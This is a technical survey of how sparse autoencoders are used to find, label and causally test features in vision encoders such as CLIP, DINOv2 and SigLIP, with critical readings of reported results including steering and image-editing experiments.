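Which layer to use depends on the token. A dictionary trained on the patch tokens output by CLIP's last layer describes vectors that have no effect on the embedding. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on patch tokens from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP encoder, the last patch tokens that can affect the embedding. They trained a second SAE on DINOv2 in the same way.

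The class token has the opposite limitation, because it may contain little to decompose in the early layers. Olson and colleagues found little feature activity in DINOv2's early layers. At layer 24, most features responded either to one ImageNet class or to many dissimilar ones. By layer 36, 90 features matched a whole group of classes in WordNet, a hierarchical database of words. These groups included whales, warships and woodwind instruments. Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 features, or about one in a thousand, covered more than 99% of the classes in such a group. Only 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original coordinates did so.

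The training images matter as well. All of these SAEs learned from ImageNet photographs, except those of Zaigrajew and colleagues, which learned from captioned web images. When Olson and colleagues trained a classifier on SAE codes instead of class tokens, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 79.7% to 81.9% for CLIP and from 83.2% to 83.8% for DINOv2. On paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes, it fell from 57.5% to 55.8% for CLIP and from 75.2% to 66.3% for DINOv2. A dictionary learned from photographs may simply lack directions that matter for art. (That can't be the whole story, since DINOv2's codes did slightly better than its class tokens on pencil sketches.)

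### From a direction to a label

A trained SAE gives thousands of numbered directions without names. Stevens and colleagues find labels for them by starting from a picture:

1. Select some patches, such as the blue feathers on a bird's wing.
2. Compute the SAE code of each selected patch and add the codes up.
3. Take the features with the largest totals.
4. For each of these, find the ImageNet pictures that activate it most, and highlight the patches responsible.
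5. Look for what the highlighted patches have in common.

Feature 6,909 of their CLIP dictionary responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They label it "Brazil". The negative examples are important because the positive ones alone wouldn't rule out a feature for South America or for flags. Feature 20,652 responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon crashes.

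They then looked for counterparts in DINOv2, which was trained without captions. Feature 9,823 responded to the same Brazilian pictures, so a test with those pictures alone would have suggested that it was another "Brazil" feature. But the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. This is a good reason to check which images in a large collection activate a feature most, as well as testing it on pictures chosen to fit a hypothesis.

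Stevens and colleagues conclude that captions taught CLIP cultural and abstract concepts that DINOv2 lacks. This is plausible, but the evidence is a few features chosen by hand. They didn't find a "Brazil" feature among DINOv2's 24,576 SAE directions, but DINOv2 may still have one, since another training run of the SAE can produce a different dictionary. The encoders also learned from different images, so captions aren't the only difference between them.

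### How much the dictionaries recover

If the SAE reconstructs an activation poorly, its features leave out part of what the encoder represents. The usual measure of reconstruction quality is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for. Allowing about 20 active features per image, Pach and colleagues reached an $R^2$ of 70.1% on CLIP's final embedding with a BatchTopK dictionary of 768 features, and 79.1% with one of 49,152. At layer 11, the extra width did not improve $R^2$, which was 74.7% for the narrowest dictionary and 73.5% for the widest.

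Allowing more active features helps more than widening the dictionary. With the Matryoshka version, $R^2$ was 31.3% for one active feature per image, 66.8% for 20 and 74.9% for 50. The features also became less monosemantic as the number rose, so the choice of 20 is a compromise. (The appendix labels this comparison as using a sixteen-fold expansion, but its figures for 20 features match those for a dictionary no wider than the embedding.)

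They also trained SAEs on SigLIP's 400-million-parameter encoder. At the final output, the average monosemanticity score rose from 0.48 for the original coordinates to 0.61 for an SAE of the same width. In layer 11 it rose only to 0.50. SigLIP has no class token in its middle layers, so these figures may not be comparable with CLIP's.

To check that features differ from one another, Pach and colleagues took the 16 training images that most strongly activated each of 12,278 features and counted shared images. About 16,000 of 75 million pairs of features, or 0.02%, had any image in common. Two random sets of 16 from ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images would overlap about as often. The result still rules out a dictionary full of near-copies, and just 20 pairs shared more than half of their combined images.

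The nested design is supposed to produce broad features first and specific ones later. Pach and colleagues tested this with five nested groups on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things labeled with their place in the taxonomic tree. For each feature, they took the images that activated it most strongly and measured the depth of their lowest common ancestor in the tree. The average depths, from the first group to the last, were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later groups were somewhat more specific, but the range was narrow and the first group was more specific than the second.

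Zaigrajew and colleagues report much better reconstruction of CLIP's final embedding. The results below use ImageNet images and an expansion factor of 8. The third column, derived from the second, compares the number of active features with the number of coordinates in the original embedding.

| SAE | Features active per image | Active features per original coordinate | Variation not recovered | Dead features |
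|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\lambda=0.003$ | 35.1% | 2.8 | 0.4% | 0 |
| TopK, $k=64$ | 5.0% | 0.4 | 17.2% | 335 |
| TopK, $k=256$ | 10.0% | 0.8 | 1.1% | 296 |
| Matryoshka, favouring small $k$ | 17.1% | 1.4 | 0.7% | 4 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 25.2% | 2.0 | 0.2% | 22 |

Dead features are those that no training image activated. The Matryoshka versions have very few, and they offer a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than the ReLU versions. The third column, however, shows how loosely these codes are "sparse". A Matryoshka code has more non-zero numbers than the embedding it is supposed to simplify, so near-perfect reconstruction is not very surprising. For ViT-L/14 it would mean over a thousand active features per image, where Pach and colleagues allow 20. Nobody can read a thousand labels for one photograph, so in practice one would look only at the strongest few, and those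 alone reconstruct the embedding less well. (The TopK codes also have more active features than $k$ permits, which suggests that the test lifted the limit.)

### Local and wider information

If the images that activate a feature most strongly all show dogs, the feature may be responding to fur, to the whole animal, or to something about the scene. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) proposes describing each feature by both its concept and its *information scope*, the extent of the image from which it draws evidence.

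Their measurement uses two crops of the same picture, shifted by one patch in each direction. Nearly all the patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, so only their position in the grid and a strip of the surrounding image differ. A feature's map should move with the content if the feature depends on what is inside a patch, but it may change if the feature depends on the wider image.

The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) compares the two maps over the patches they share. Ro and colleagues scale each map to sum to one and calculate how far the activation would have to move to turn one map into the other. They divide this distance by the diagonal of the shared grid and average over the five images that activate the feature most. For ViT-L/14, the shared grid is 15 by 15, with a diagonal of about 21.2 patches. If all of a feature's activation is on the dog's ear in one crop and on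 grass six patches away in the other, the score for that image is $6/21.2=0.28$.

In dictionaries trained on patch tokens from the last layer of three CLIP encoders, most features had low scores, and a smaller group had clearly higher ones. For ViT-L/14, a cut-off of 0.20 separated 27,887 low-scoring features from 4,881 high-scoring ones. The high-scoring features were active mainly on the tokens with unusually large norms, which hold whole-image information. Their average activation was 172 on those tokens and under 3 on the others. DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and the supervised classifier DeiT3 showed a similar split.

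To find out what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted its share of the reconstruction from the patch tokens and trained a new linear classifier on what was left. These are the segmentation results (mIoU) on the ADE20K dataset:

| Encoder | Nothing removed | High-CDS features removed | Low-CDS features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| DINOv2 Base | 25.3 | 26.1 | 15.5 |
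| SigLIP 2 Base | 35.6 | 35.4 | 16.9 |

Segmentation evidently depends on the low-scoring features. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the low-scoring group is several times larger and accounts for most of the activation in ordinary patches, and no control removed equally many features at random. On ImageNet classification, removing the high-scoring features slightly improved accuracy for all three CLIP encoders. Removing the low-scoring ones lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 78.3% for ViT-L/14 but raised it from 80.7% to 82.9% for the 336-pixel version, so the wider information that remains can be enough to classify an image. The CLIP results all concern tokens that the encoder discards. SigLIP 2 pools its last patch tokens, so its results are also relevant to the image embedding.

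The score measures whether a feature's location is stable, which is somewhat different from measuring its scope. A detector for whole dogs that activates on the dog in both crops gets a low score, just as a fur detector does. A high score is better evidence about scope, since identical pixels gave different activations. Users shouldn't read a high-scoring feature's map as a location.

### Features that texts don't share

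Researchers can also train an SAE on CLIP's image and text embeddings together, since both have the same length. They can then check whether each feature is active for images, texts or both. Naming a feature by comparing its direction with text embeddings makes sense only if the feature is active for texts.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, measure this with a Modality Dominance Score. For $m$ image-caption pairs, let $c^I_{ik}$ and $c^T_{ik}$ be the activations of feature $k$ for the $i$-th image and its caption. The score is

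$$R_k=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{c^I_{ik}}{c^I_{ik}+c^T_{ik}} .$$

A feature that is active only for images scores 1, and one that is equally active for images and text scores 0.5. Yan and colleagues call a feature image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average, and text-dominant if it is more than one standard deviation below. Because these thresholds are relative, about 16% of features would fall in each group if the scores followed a bell curve, however small the differences between their scores were.

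The examples, from CLIP's ViT-B/32, are more informative than the group sizes. The pictures that most activated one image-dominant feature showed repetitive patterns in many shapes and colours, and those for another showed various objects in ocean blue. The captions that most activated the first feature included one about a seamless pattern, but also one about whether a new showroom could signal a start. "Repetitive pattern" and "ocean blue" are good descriptions of these visual qualities, although Yan and colleagues call them hard to put into words. More likely, people seldom mention such qualities in captions, so CLIP's training did little to connect the words with the pictures.

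Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* that standard SAEs don't very cleanly separate features shared by images and text from features specific to one of them. They assume that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation for images as for texts. During training, they give the SAE a small reward when an image and its caption have similar codes. On artificial data with known concepts, this helped recover the shared concepts and didn't produce false ones when the data had none.

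They compared SAEs with and without the reward on six encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Each dictionary was eight times as wide as the embedding and used about 20 features at a time. The reward hardly changed reconstruction. For SigLIP 2, $R^2$ was 88.4% without it and 88.5% with it. But the ratio of image-text alignment explained by shared features to that explained by one-sided features rose from 0.33 to 4.23 for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and from 0.71 to 1.48 for SigLIP 2. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the same embeddings equally well but differ considerably in which features appear to connect images with texts.

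Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared features carry the entire alignment. They tested this by removing one-sided features and measuring the change in how often a search finds the right match. With the new SAEs, their measure of this change was within about 0.02 of zero for five encoders but 0.125 for CLIP's ViT-B/32, so "entire" is a fair summary for most of the encoders but too strong for that one. Removing the one-sided features also nearly closed the modality gap. A few very active ones, which behave almost like constants marking an input as an image or a text, caused much of the gap.

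Write the image embedding as a shared part plus an image-only part, $\mathbf{u}=\mathbf{g}_I+\mathbf{o}_I$, and the text vector as $\mathbf{t}=\mathbf{g}_T+\mathbf{o}_T$. If image-only, text-only and shared directions are all at right angles to one another, then

$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{t}=\mathbf{g}_I\cdot\mathbf{g}_T .$$

An image-only feature then has no effect on this dot product for any caption, and its direction is at right angles to every text vector. In a real encoder the angles are only approximately right, so one word will still be nearest to the feature, but small errors determine which one. Dhimoïla and colleagues found image-only features for things like badly cropped pictures. A person can recognise such a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, but a search through text vectors probably can't identify it.

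It seems sensible to check whether a feature is shared between images and text before naming it with text, and to use images for the rest. Zaigrajew and colleagues match SAE directions to a vocabulary by cosine similarity and report over 120 verified concepts, which is at most 3% of the features, since their smallest dictionary has 4,096. Some of the others may be image-only, but a feature could also remain unnamed because the vocabulary lacks the right word or because the feature is polysemantic.

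### Other ways to get sparse features

An SAE is fitted to one layer of an already trained encoder and represents each feature as a single direction. Sparse CLIP instead trains the encoder itself to be sparse, cross-layer transcoders span several layers, and block-sparse dictionaries represent a feature with a group of directions.

Sparse CLIP (2026) builds sparsity into the model's training, so the embedding itself is sparse and doesn't need to be reconstructed. An SAE's reconstruction always differs from the real activation, and that difference is left unexplained. Sparsity also gives us a reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful, because rotating a sparse vector usually makes it less sparse: turning $(1,0)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,\,0.71)$.

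Building sparsity into an encoder's output requires training a new model on a very large number of image-text pairs, and the resulting features explain that model rather than the CLIP and SigLIP encoders already in use. Sparse output also doesn't make the patch tokens inside the encoder easier to read.

Yan and colleagues kept CLIP fixed and trained a small network on top of it with a contrastive loss, allowing only non-negative outputs. This takes far less compute than training a new encoder. They measured how similar the images that most strongly activate a feature are to each other. The network's features scored 0.161, compared with 0.120 for an SAE's features and 0.113 for CLIP's own coordinates. But the network has two layers and no decoder, so its features aren't directions in CLIP's embedding space and don't sum to the embedding.

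Cross-layer transcoders address a different weakness. An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the encoder computed it. Because the residual stream carries information forward, SAEs trained on 24 layers may also learn the same "dog" feature many times. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output through a sparse code, so its features stand for steps of the computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature that becomes active in one layer can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

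$$\hat{\mathbf{m}}_\ell=\mathbf{b}_\ell+\sum_{k\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf{c}_k .$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_k$ is the code in layer $k$. One feature can thus replace a chain of near-copies, which makes it easier to trace how an early feature leads to a later one.

This takes many parameters. With 24 layers there are $24\times25/2=300$ decoder matrices. At a width of 1,024 and 8,192 features per layer, they contain about 2.5 billion parameters, roughly eight times as many as the whole Large encoder. Prediction errors can build up from layer to layer, and a transcoder that predicts the outputs well may still compute them differently from the original MLPs. The transcoder also leaves attention unexplained, which is a serious omission for CLIP because Gandelsman and colleagues found that its neurons act on the embedding mainly through later attention heads.

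Block-sparse dictionaries are designed for concepts that need more than one dimension. An ordinary SAE feature represents how much of something is present, which suits "striped" reasonably well, but hue runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red. Suppose an encoder represents hue by the angle $\theta$ of a point $(\cos\theta,\,\sin\theta)$. An SAE that uses one direction at a time needs many features to cover the circle. With 12 evenly spaced directions, a hue can be up to 15 degrees from the nearest one, which leaves a squared error of up to $\sin^2 15^\circ$, or about 7%. The dictionary then contains 12 colour features that seem separate, and it doesn't show that they form a circle.

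A block-sparse dictionary groups its directions and makes whole groups active or inactive. One way to do this is to replace the SAE's penalty with

$$\lambda\sum_{g}\lVert\mathbf{c}_g\rVert ,$$

where $\mathbf{c}_g$ holds the entries of group $g$, which may now be negative. A single block of two directions represents every hue exactly, and the position inside the block gives the colour.

However, researchers have to choose the block size. Blocks that are too small still split the concept, and blocks that are too large can combine unrelated concepts that often appear together. Blocks are also harder to label. The images that activate a hue block most strongly may come from anywhere on the circle, so the block could look polysemantic, with red cars alongside green leaves. Labelling it requires comparing images at different positions within the block to see what changes. The axes inside a block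 are also arbitrary, because rotating them changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so the individual coordinates within a block are as hard to interpret as CLIP's own.

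## Testing features by changing them

The images and patches that activate an SAE feature most strongly often fit several labels. Suppose a feature activates most strongly on the black letters of the CAFE board and, across a large collection, on shop signs and posters. It might respond to lettering, to black on white, or to any thin dark strokes. If these nearly always occur together in the collection, looking at more of the top images won't show which one the feature responds to. Two features can even have the same top images and highlighted patches while one responds to the colour of a bird's plumage and the other to its texture.

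The highlighted patch may also be the wrong place to look, since attention can bring in evidence from the other side of the picture.

### Finding the patches that cause an activation

A feature's activation at one token is a single number, so it can serve as an explanation target, just like an image-text score. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, use this to find the part of the image behind an activation. Their method, CaFE, works as follows:

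1. Run the image through a CLIP ViT-L/14 and compute the SAE code of every token in one layer.
2. Find the token where the chosen feature is most active, and make that activation the target.
3. Pass the value back through the SAE's encoder and then through the vision transformer, using AttnLRP, a version of LRP with its own rules for attention.
4. Read off the score of each input patch.

The result is a map of what the feature depended on, which can differ greatly from a map of where it was active. A feature that Han and colleagues call "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor. The CaFE map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only when pills and a frowning face appeared together. Another feature seemed to detect open mouths but also depended on eyes and a nose.

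To check the maps, they started from a blank image, inserted the original patches in order of their scores and measured how quickly the activation returned. It returned much faster than when they inserted the patches where the feature was most active. AttnLRP also did better than plain gradients, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, a masking method. This is decent evidence that the patches the maps score highly are enough to produce the activation. As with other insertion tests, some caution is needed because the partly blank images may be unfamiliar to the encoder.

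Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the CaFE map. Such features were rare before layer 9, where all of them were active only at the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, with examples such as "knight in armour" and "three". With a sample of 100, the margin of error around that figure runs from about 8% to 22%. The first 100 features also may not be typical. The SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, and if they nest groups of features, training pushes the first ones to be broad. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-sorting is subjective.

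CaFE helps with the second kind of ambiguity but not the first. A map that highlights the letters on the board doesn't show whether their shape or their colour mattered.

### Editing a patch and drawing the result

One way to tell whether a feature responds to shape or colour is to strengthen or weaken it inside the encoder and see what changes. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Activation to Intervention* with a method called RecSAEI, which turns the edited tokens back into a picture.

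Let $\mathbf{h}_p$ be the token of patch $p$, $c_{p,k}$ the activation of feature $k$ there, and $\mathbf{w}_k$ the feature's direction in the SAE's decoder. The edit is

$$\mathbf{h}'_p=\mathbf{h}_p+(\gamma-1)\,c_{p,k}\,\mathbf{w}_k .$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ changes nothing, $\gamma=0$ removes the feature, and $\gamma=4$ makes it four times as strong. Changing the code and letting the SAE rebuild the token would be simpler, but it would also introduce the SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose a token is $(5,3)$, the SAE rebuilds it as $(4,3)$, and feature $k$ contributes $(2,0)$ to that reconstruction. Doubling the feature with the formula gives $(7,3)$. Rebuilding the token from the edited code gives $(6,3)$, so the reconstruction error cancels half of the intended change.

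Gu and colleagues edit only the patches that together hold 80% of the feature's activation in the image, with a minimum of four. The edit goes in just before the encoder's last layer. That layer then processes the edited tokens, and an image decoder draws a picture from its output. (This decoder is a separate network that reconstructs images from an encoder's patch tokens. It has nothing to do with the SAE's decoder, which is a single matrix.)

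In one example, the top images for a feature showed birds with pale tail feathers. The feature could have stood for the colour, for the pose of the tail, or for birds in flight. When Gu and colleagues turned the feature up, the tail became whiter.

They tested whether such pictures help in general with a prediction task on two encoders, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, a recent successor to DINOv2. For each encoder and dataset, they picked 1,000 features at random, after excluding those that were almost never active, active too often or active mainly on the background. Each feature came with five pairs of photographs. The photographs in each pair had very similar patch tokens overall, but the feature was much stronger in one of them. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received some evidence about the feature and predicted which photograph activated it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

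| Evidence | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 59.8% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| Top images and edits | 68.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0% | 67.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| Top and bottom images and edits | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

NABirds is a collection of bird photographs sorted by species, so its features tend to stand for finer details than ImageNet's. The "bottom" images are the ones that activate the feature least.

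Adding the edits to the top and bottom images raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. Four of the comparisons used a second bird dataset and a car dataset. With 5,000 pairs, each percentage has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so no single gain is strong evidence that the edits help, but the seven together probably are.

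Adding bottom images to the top images helped more, raising accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and it requires no image decoder. It is probably a good first step for anyone labelling features by hand.

Some of the 1.8-point gain from the edits on NABirds may also come from heat maps. The instructions for the last condition mention a heat map of the feature's activation on each top image, but those for the condition with only top and bottom images do not, so the judge may not have had heat maps in that condition.

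The results also depend on which features are selected. In two smaller tests on NABirds with DINOv3, each with 200 features, the top images and their heat maps gave 70.6% and 63.4%. The edits added 1.5 and 2.0 points, so their effect varied less than the overall results.

The useful information in the edits was also hard to put into words. In the second of these tests, the judge's accuracy was 67.3% with a one-sentence description based on the top and bottom images, and 67.1% with one based on the edits as well. When the judge was given the images themselves, adding the edits raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%.

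### From the class token back to the patches

The image decoder draws from patch tokens only, so editing the class token wouldn't change the picture. For a feature $c$ of the class token, Gu and colleagues therefore look for patch features that influence it:

1. Compute the gradient $\mathbf{g}_p$ of the feature's activation with respect to each patch token entering the last layer. Keep the patches that hold 80% of the total gradient length.
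2. For every patch feature $k$, compute the sensitivity $q_{p,k}=\mathbf{g}_p\cdot\mathbf{w}_k$, which measures how fast $c$ changes as $k$ gets stronger at patch $p$.
3. Score each patch feature by $\sum_p|c_{p,k}\,q_{p,k}|$ and keep the $K$ highest.
4. Move each patch along $\mathbf{v}_p=\sum_k q_{p,k}\mathbf{w}_k$, with the sum over the chosen features and the total size of the move fixed in advance.

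The direction $\mathbf{v}_p$ is the part of the gradient that lies along the patch features active in the image. For example, if the gradient is $(3,4)$, the two patch features point along the axes, and only the first is active, then $\mathbf{v}_p=(3,0)$.

Including the activation in step 3 excludes features that are absent from the selected patches. Without it, 96% of the top 128 features were inactive in those patches, and the edits became unstable at higher strengths. Ranking by score can differ greatly from ranking by sensitivity. For one class-token feature, the patch feature ranked second by score was 146th by sensitivity.

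The same patch feature scored highest in all three decompositions that Gu and colleagues show in detail. It is active mostly on the background around an object, and they call it "elsewhere", following earlier work. In one decomposition it scored 79.1, and the next highest feature scored 24.9. The largest contributor to a detailed feature of a bird can therefore be a very general signal that an object is present. This may be why edits with only a few patch features were not very selective. Edits with more than 32 patch features changed the target feature more, relative to other class-token features, than the plain gradient did.

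These experiments used DINOv3 because SigLIP 2 has no class token. It is still unknown whether CLIP's class-token features break down in a similar way.

### How much of the change the image decoder adds

The image decoder has probably never received patch tokens like the edited ones, but it will still produce an image from them. If white tails usually come with dark backs in the decoder's training images, turning up a "white tail" feature might also darken the back in the image, even if the feature has nothing to do with backs. The decoder may also fail to show a change that is present in the tokens.

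Gu and colleagues partly test for this with a round trip. They feed the drawn picture back into the encoder and measure the feature again, relative to a picture drawn without any edit. These are the results for class-token features on NABirds:

| Direction of the edit | Strength | Change inside the encoder | Change after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 256 patch features | 0.01 | 50.7 | 12.6 |
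| Plain gradient | 0.03 | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 256 patch features | 0.03 | 99.8 | 33.9 |

With the patch features, only a quarter to a third of the change remains. The plain gradient has a far larger effect inside the encoder, but at the higher strength the picture becomes incoherent and the feature is weaker than before.

The round trip is less reliable for features of single patches. After an edit, these features moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with 87.0% for class-token features. In more than a third of cases, then, the encoder doesn't detect the intended change in the edited picture. Users can catch these failures by checking the encoder's response to a pair of pictures before interpreting them.

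An edit can pass the check and still change other parts of the picture. For example, the "white tail" feature could go up even if the back also darkened. Gu and colleagues found that changing one SigLIP 2 feature regularly produced more green herbs, and changing one DINOv3 feature regularly produced taller, brighter headlights. But the results would be just as consistent if the decoder added the same thing whichever feature was changed. A useful control would be to edit the same patches by the same amount along another feature's direction and compare the pictures.

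The prediction test is better evidence on this point because it uses real photographs. If the drawn changes were mostly artifacts of the decoder, they shouldn't help predict activations on new photographs. They helped a little, but for DINOv3 on ImageNet, accuracy was 3.3 points lower with the top images and the drawn changes together than with the top images alone.

### Which features a score depends on

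A feature with a clear meaning may still have no influence on the output. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, ask how much each feature of CLIP's class token contributes to an image-text score. They trained SAEs with 30,000 features on the class token after the last layer, and estimate the effect of setting a feature's activation $c_j$ to zero by

$$R_j=c_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial c_j}.$$

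This needs one backward pass for all the features together. If we ignore the final layer normalisation and projection, and write $\mathbf{h}$ for the class token, $\mathbf{u}$ for the same vector scaled to length one, $\mathbf{t}$ for the text vector and $\mathbf{w}_j$ for the feature's direction, also of length one, it works out as

$$R_j=\frac{c_j}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}\big(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{t}-s\,\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{u}\big).$$

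The first term in the brackets is token decoding applied to the feature's direction. The second is a correction needed because the score is a cosine, which falls when a feature lengthens the embedding without matching the text.

Suppose the dog photograph has 3 units of "lettering" along $(1,0)$ and 4 units of "dog" along $(0,1)$, and the text vector for "a café" is $(1,0)$. Then $\mathbf{h}=(3,4)$ has length 5 and the score is 0.6. Token decoding gives lettering a 1 and dog a 0, which suggests that the dog is irrelevant. The formula gives $0.6\times(1-0.36)=0.384$ for lettering and $0.8\times(0-0.48)=-0.384$ for dog. Removing lettering lowers the score by 0.6, and removing the dog raises it by 0.4, so the estimates have the right signs but are too small in magnitude. They also sum to zero, as such products must when the target is a cosine, so they aren't shares of the score.

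Dreyer and colleagues tested the estimates on 100 ImageNet classes by deleting up to ten features per image, starting with the highest-ranked. They also ran an insertion test, in which they started with no features and added them back in ranked order. Activation times gradient did well in both tests. Activation times the token-decoding value was about as good for deletion but often worse for insertion. Ranking by activation alone did poorly, and in the two larger encoders the first deletion had an odd effect. The most active feature in those encoders may contribute nothing to the score or even lower it.

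They then searched for features that matter when they shouldn't. For a class such as "crane", they computed each feature's mean contribution $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over about 200 pictures of that class. For pictures of other things that nevertheless score highly with the class name, they flagged any feature with

$$\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}>3$$

and inspected the flagged features by hand. In a CLIP ViT-B/16 they found 232 failures of four kinds:

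| Kind of failure | Cases | Change from a fuller class description |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings ("crane" as bird or machine) | 76 | +0.135 |
| Compound nouns ("Egyptian cat") | 78 | +0.060 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.068 |
| Spurious visual correlations | 57 | −0.001 |

The last column shows how much a longer description of the class improved CLIP's ability to separate true pictures from the misleading ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The test for spurious correlations also included 50 cases known from earlier work.)

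About two thirds of these failures seem to come from the text rather than the image encoder. When a construction crane scores highly with "crane", the encoder has recognised the machine, but one text vector has to represent both meanings of the word. The last column is consistent with this, since changing the text helped most with ambiguous words and did not help with spurious correlations. Simple classifiers trained on the image embeddings, which use no text vectors, handled ambiguous words and writing better than CLIP but spurious correlations worse.

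In a separate search, Dreyer and colleagues found features for watermarks, car logos and the letter O, none of which matched any class name on a long list. They used strong activation instead of $R_j$ for this search, so it shows what the encoder represents but not what any score depends on.

They got closer to a real test of dependence with a medical version of CLIP. On its embeddings of skin photographs, they trained a classifier to recognise melanoma, and two of the most influential features for "not melanoma" turned out to represent red or pink backgrounds. So they made the photographs redder. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as one would expect if redness counts as evidence against melanoma. (The change reddened the lesion along with the background, so it doesn't show which of the two mattered.)

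The researchers repaired the classifier by retraining it on embeddings shifted by random amounts along a "red" direction. They used the feature only to sort images by redness, then computed the direction by subtracting the average embedding of the less red images from that of the redder ones. After retraining, reddening lowered the classifier's performance on melanomas by about 5 points instead of about 21.

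### Reading an intervention through a language model

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a way to amplify features without generating an image. The method strengthens all the active SAE features of a class token at once and uses the resulting difference as a steering direction inside the encoder. It requires no labels or language model, but it can't isolate the effect of any one feature because it changes them all together.

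When the encoder is part of a system that writes answers, researchers can change a single feature and see how the answer changes. Pach and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* with LLaVA, which combines a CLIP encoder with a language model. They trained an SAE on the encoder's tokens after layer 22, set one feature to a fixed value at every token, and passed the SAE's reconstruction to the unchanged language model.

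When the model was given a plain white image and asked for a short love poem, turning up a "pencil" feature made the poem mention properties of pencils and, at higher values, only pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. In the description of a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, the knives first became wooden utensils and then disappeared, while the board and the strawberries stayed. The language model may well have filled in wooden utensils as something else that could lie on a cutting board.

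In a larger test, the researchers steered the model by turning up each of 1,000 features in turn and asked it to describe a white image in one word. They used CLIP to measure the similarity between that word and the 16 images that most activate the feature. The average similarity was 0.212 without steering and 0.259 with it. For comparison, random pairs of images and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283, so the gain from steering was about half the difference between random and correct pairs.

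In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use steering to label features. They give the encoder a white image, add a feature's direction to every token in a middle layer, and ask the language model what it sees. They use the SigLIP encoder in Gemma 3 and the encoder in InternVL3-14B, another open vision-language model. They add the direction to the original tokens, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the output, whereas it does in LLaVA.

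The researchers scored each label by generating images from it and measuring how often a generated image activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3, this happened 67.5% of the time with labels from steering alone and 79.1% with labels from the feature's top five images and their heat maps. Steering while the language model looked at the top images gave the best result, 83.8%.

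Steering alone therefore produces weaker labels, but it can avoid mistaking a background feature for an animal feature. For one feature, the label from top images described a bird on a branch among blossoms, whereas steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features where the two methods differed most in how well the label matched the active patches. When top images were shown with heat maps, 125 of these features got an animal label where steering had given a background label. (They report this as 47.7% for Gemma 3, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%.) Because these features were selected as extreme cases, the share is weak evidence about features in general. Hiding the inactive patches instead of colouring the active ones, a much simpler remedy than steering, reduced the number to 23.

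A label obtained this way depends on both the encoder and the language model. Ferrando and colleagues increased the language model's size from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters while keeping everything else fixed, including the feature and the edit, and the labels improved each time. A vague label is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no clear meaning.

A specific label could also be made up, because the language model produces a description whatever tokens it receives. To check this, Ferrando and colleagues added random vectors of the same length, and also the directions of other randomly chosen features. The labels fitted much worse on every measure they used. A label's content therefore depends on the direction, but any particular label could still be wrong.

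Even a correct label describes an unusual situation, because no photograph has the same feature in every patch. Adding the feature everywhere also removes any information about shape or location, so features that depend on where something is may be hard to recover this way.

The pencil experiment also doesn't show that the same feature affects CLIP's image embedding or any image-text score, because LLaVA's language model receives the image as patch tokens. Testing this would require making the same edit and measuring the embedding.

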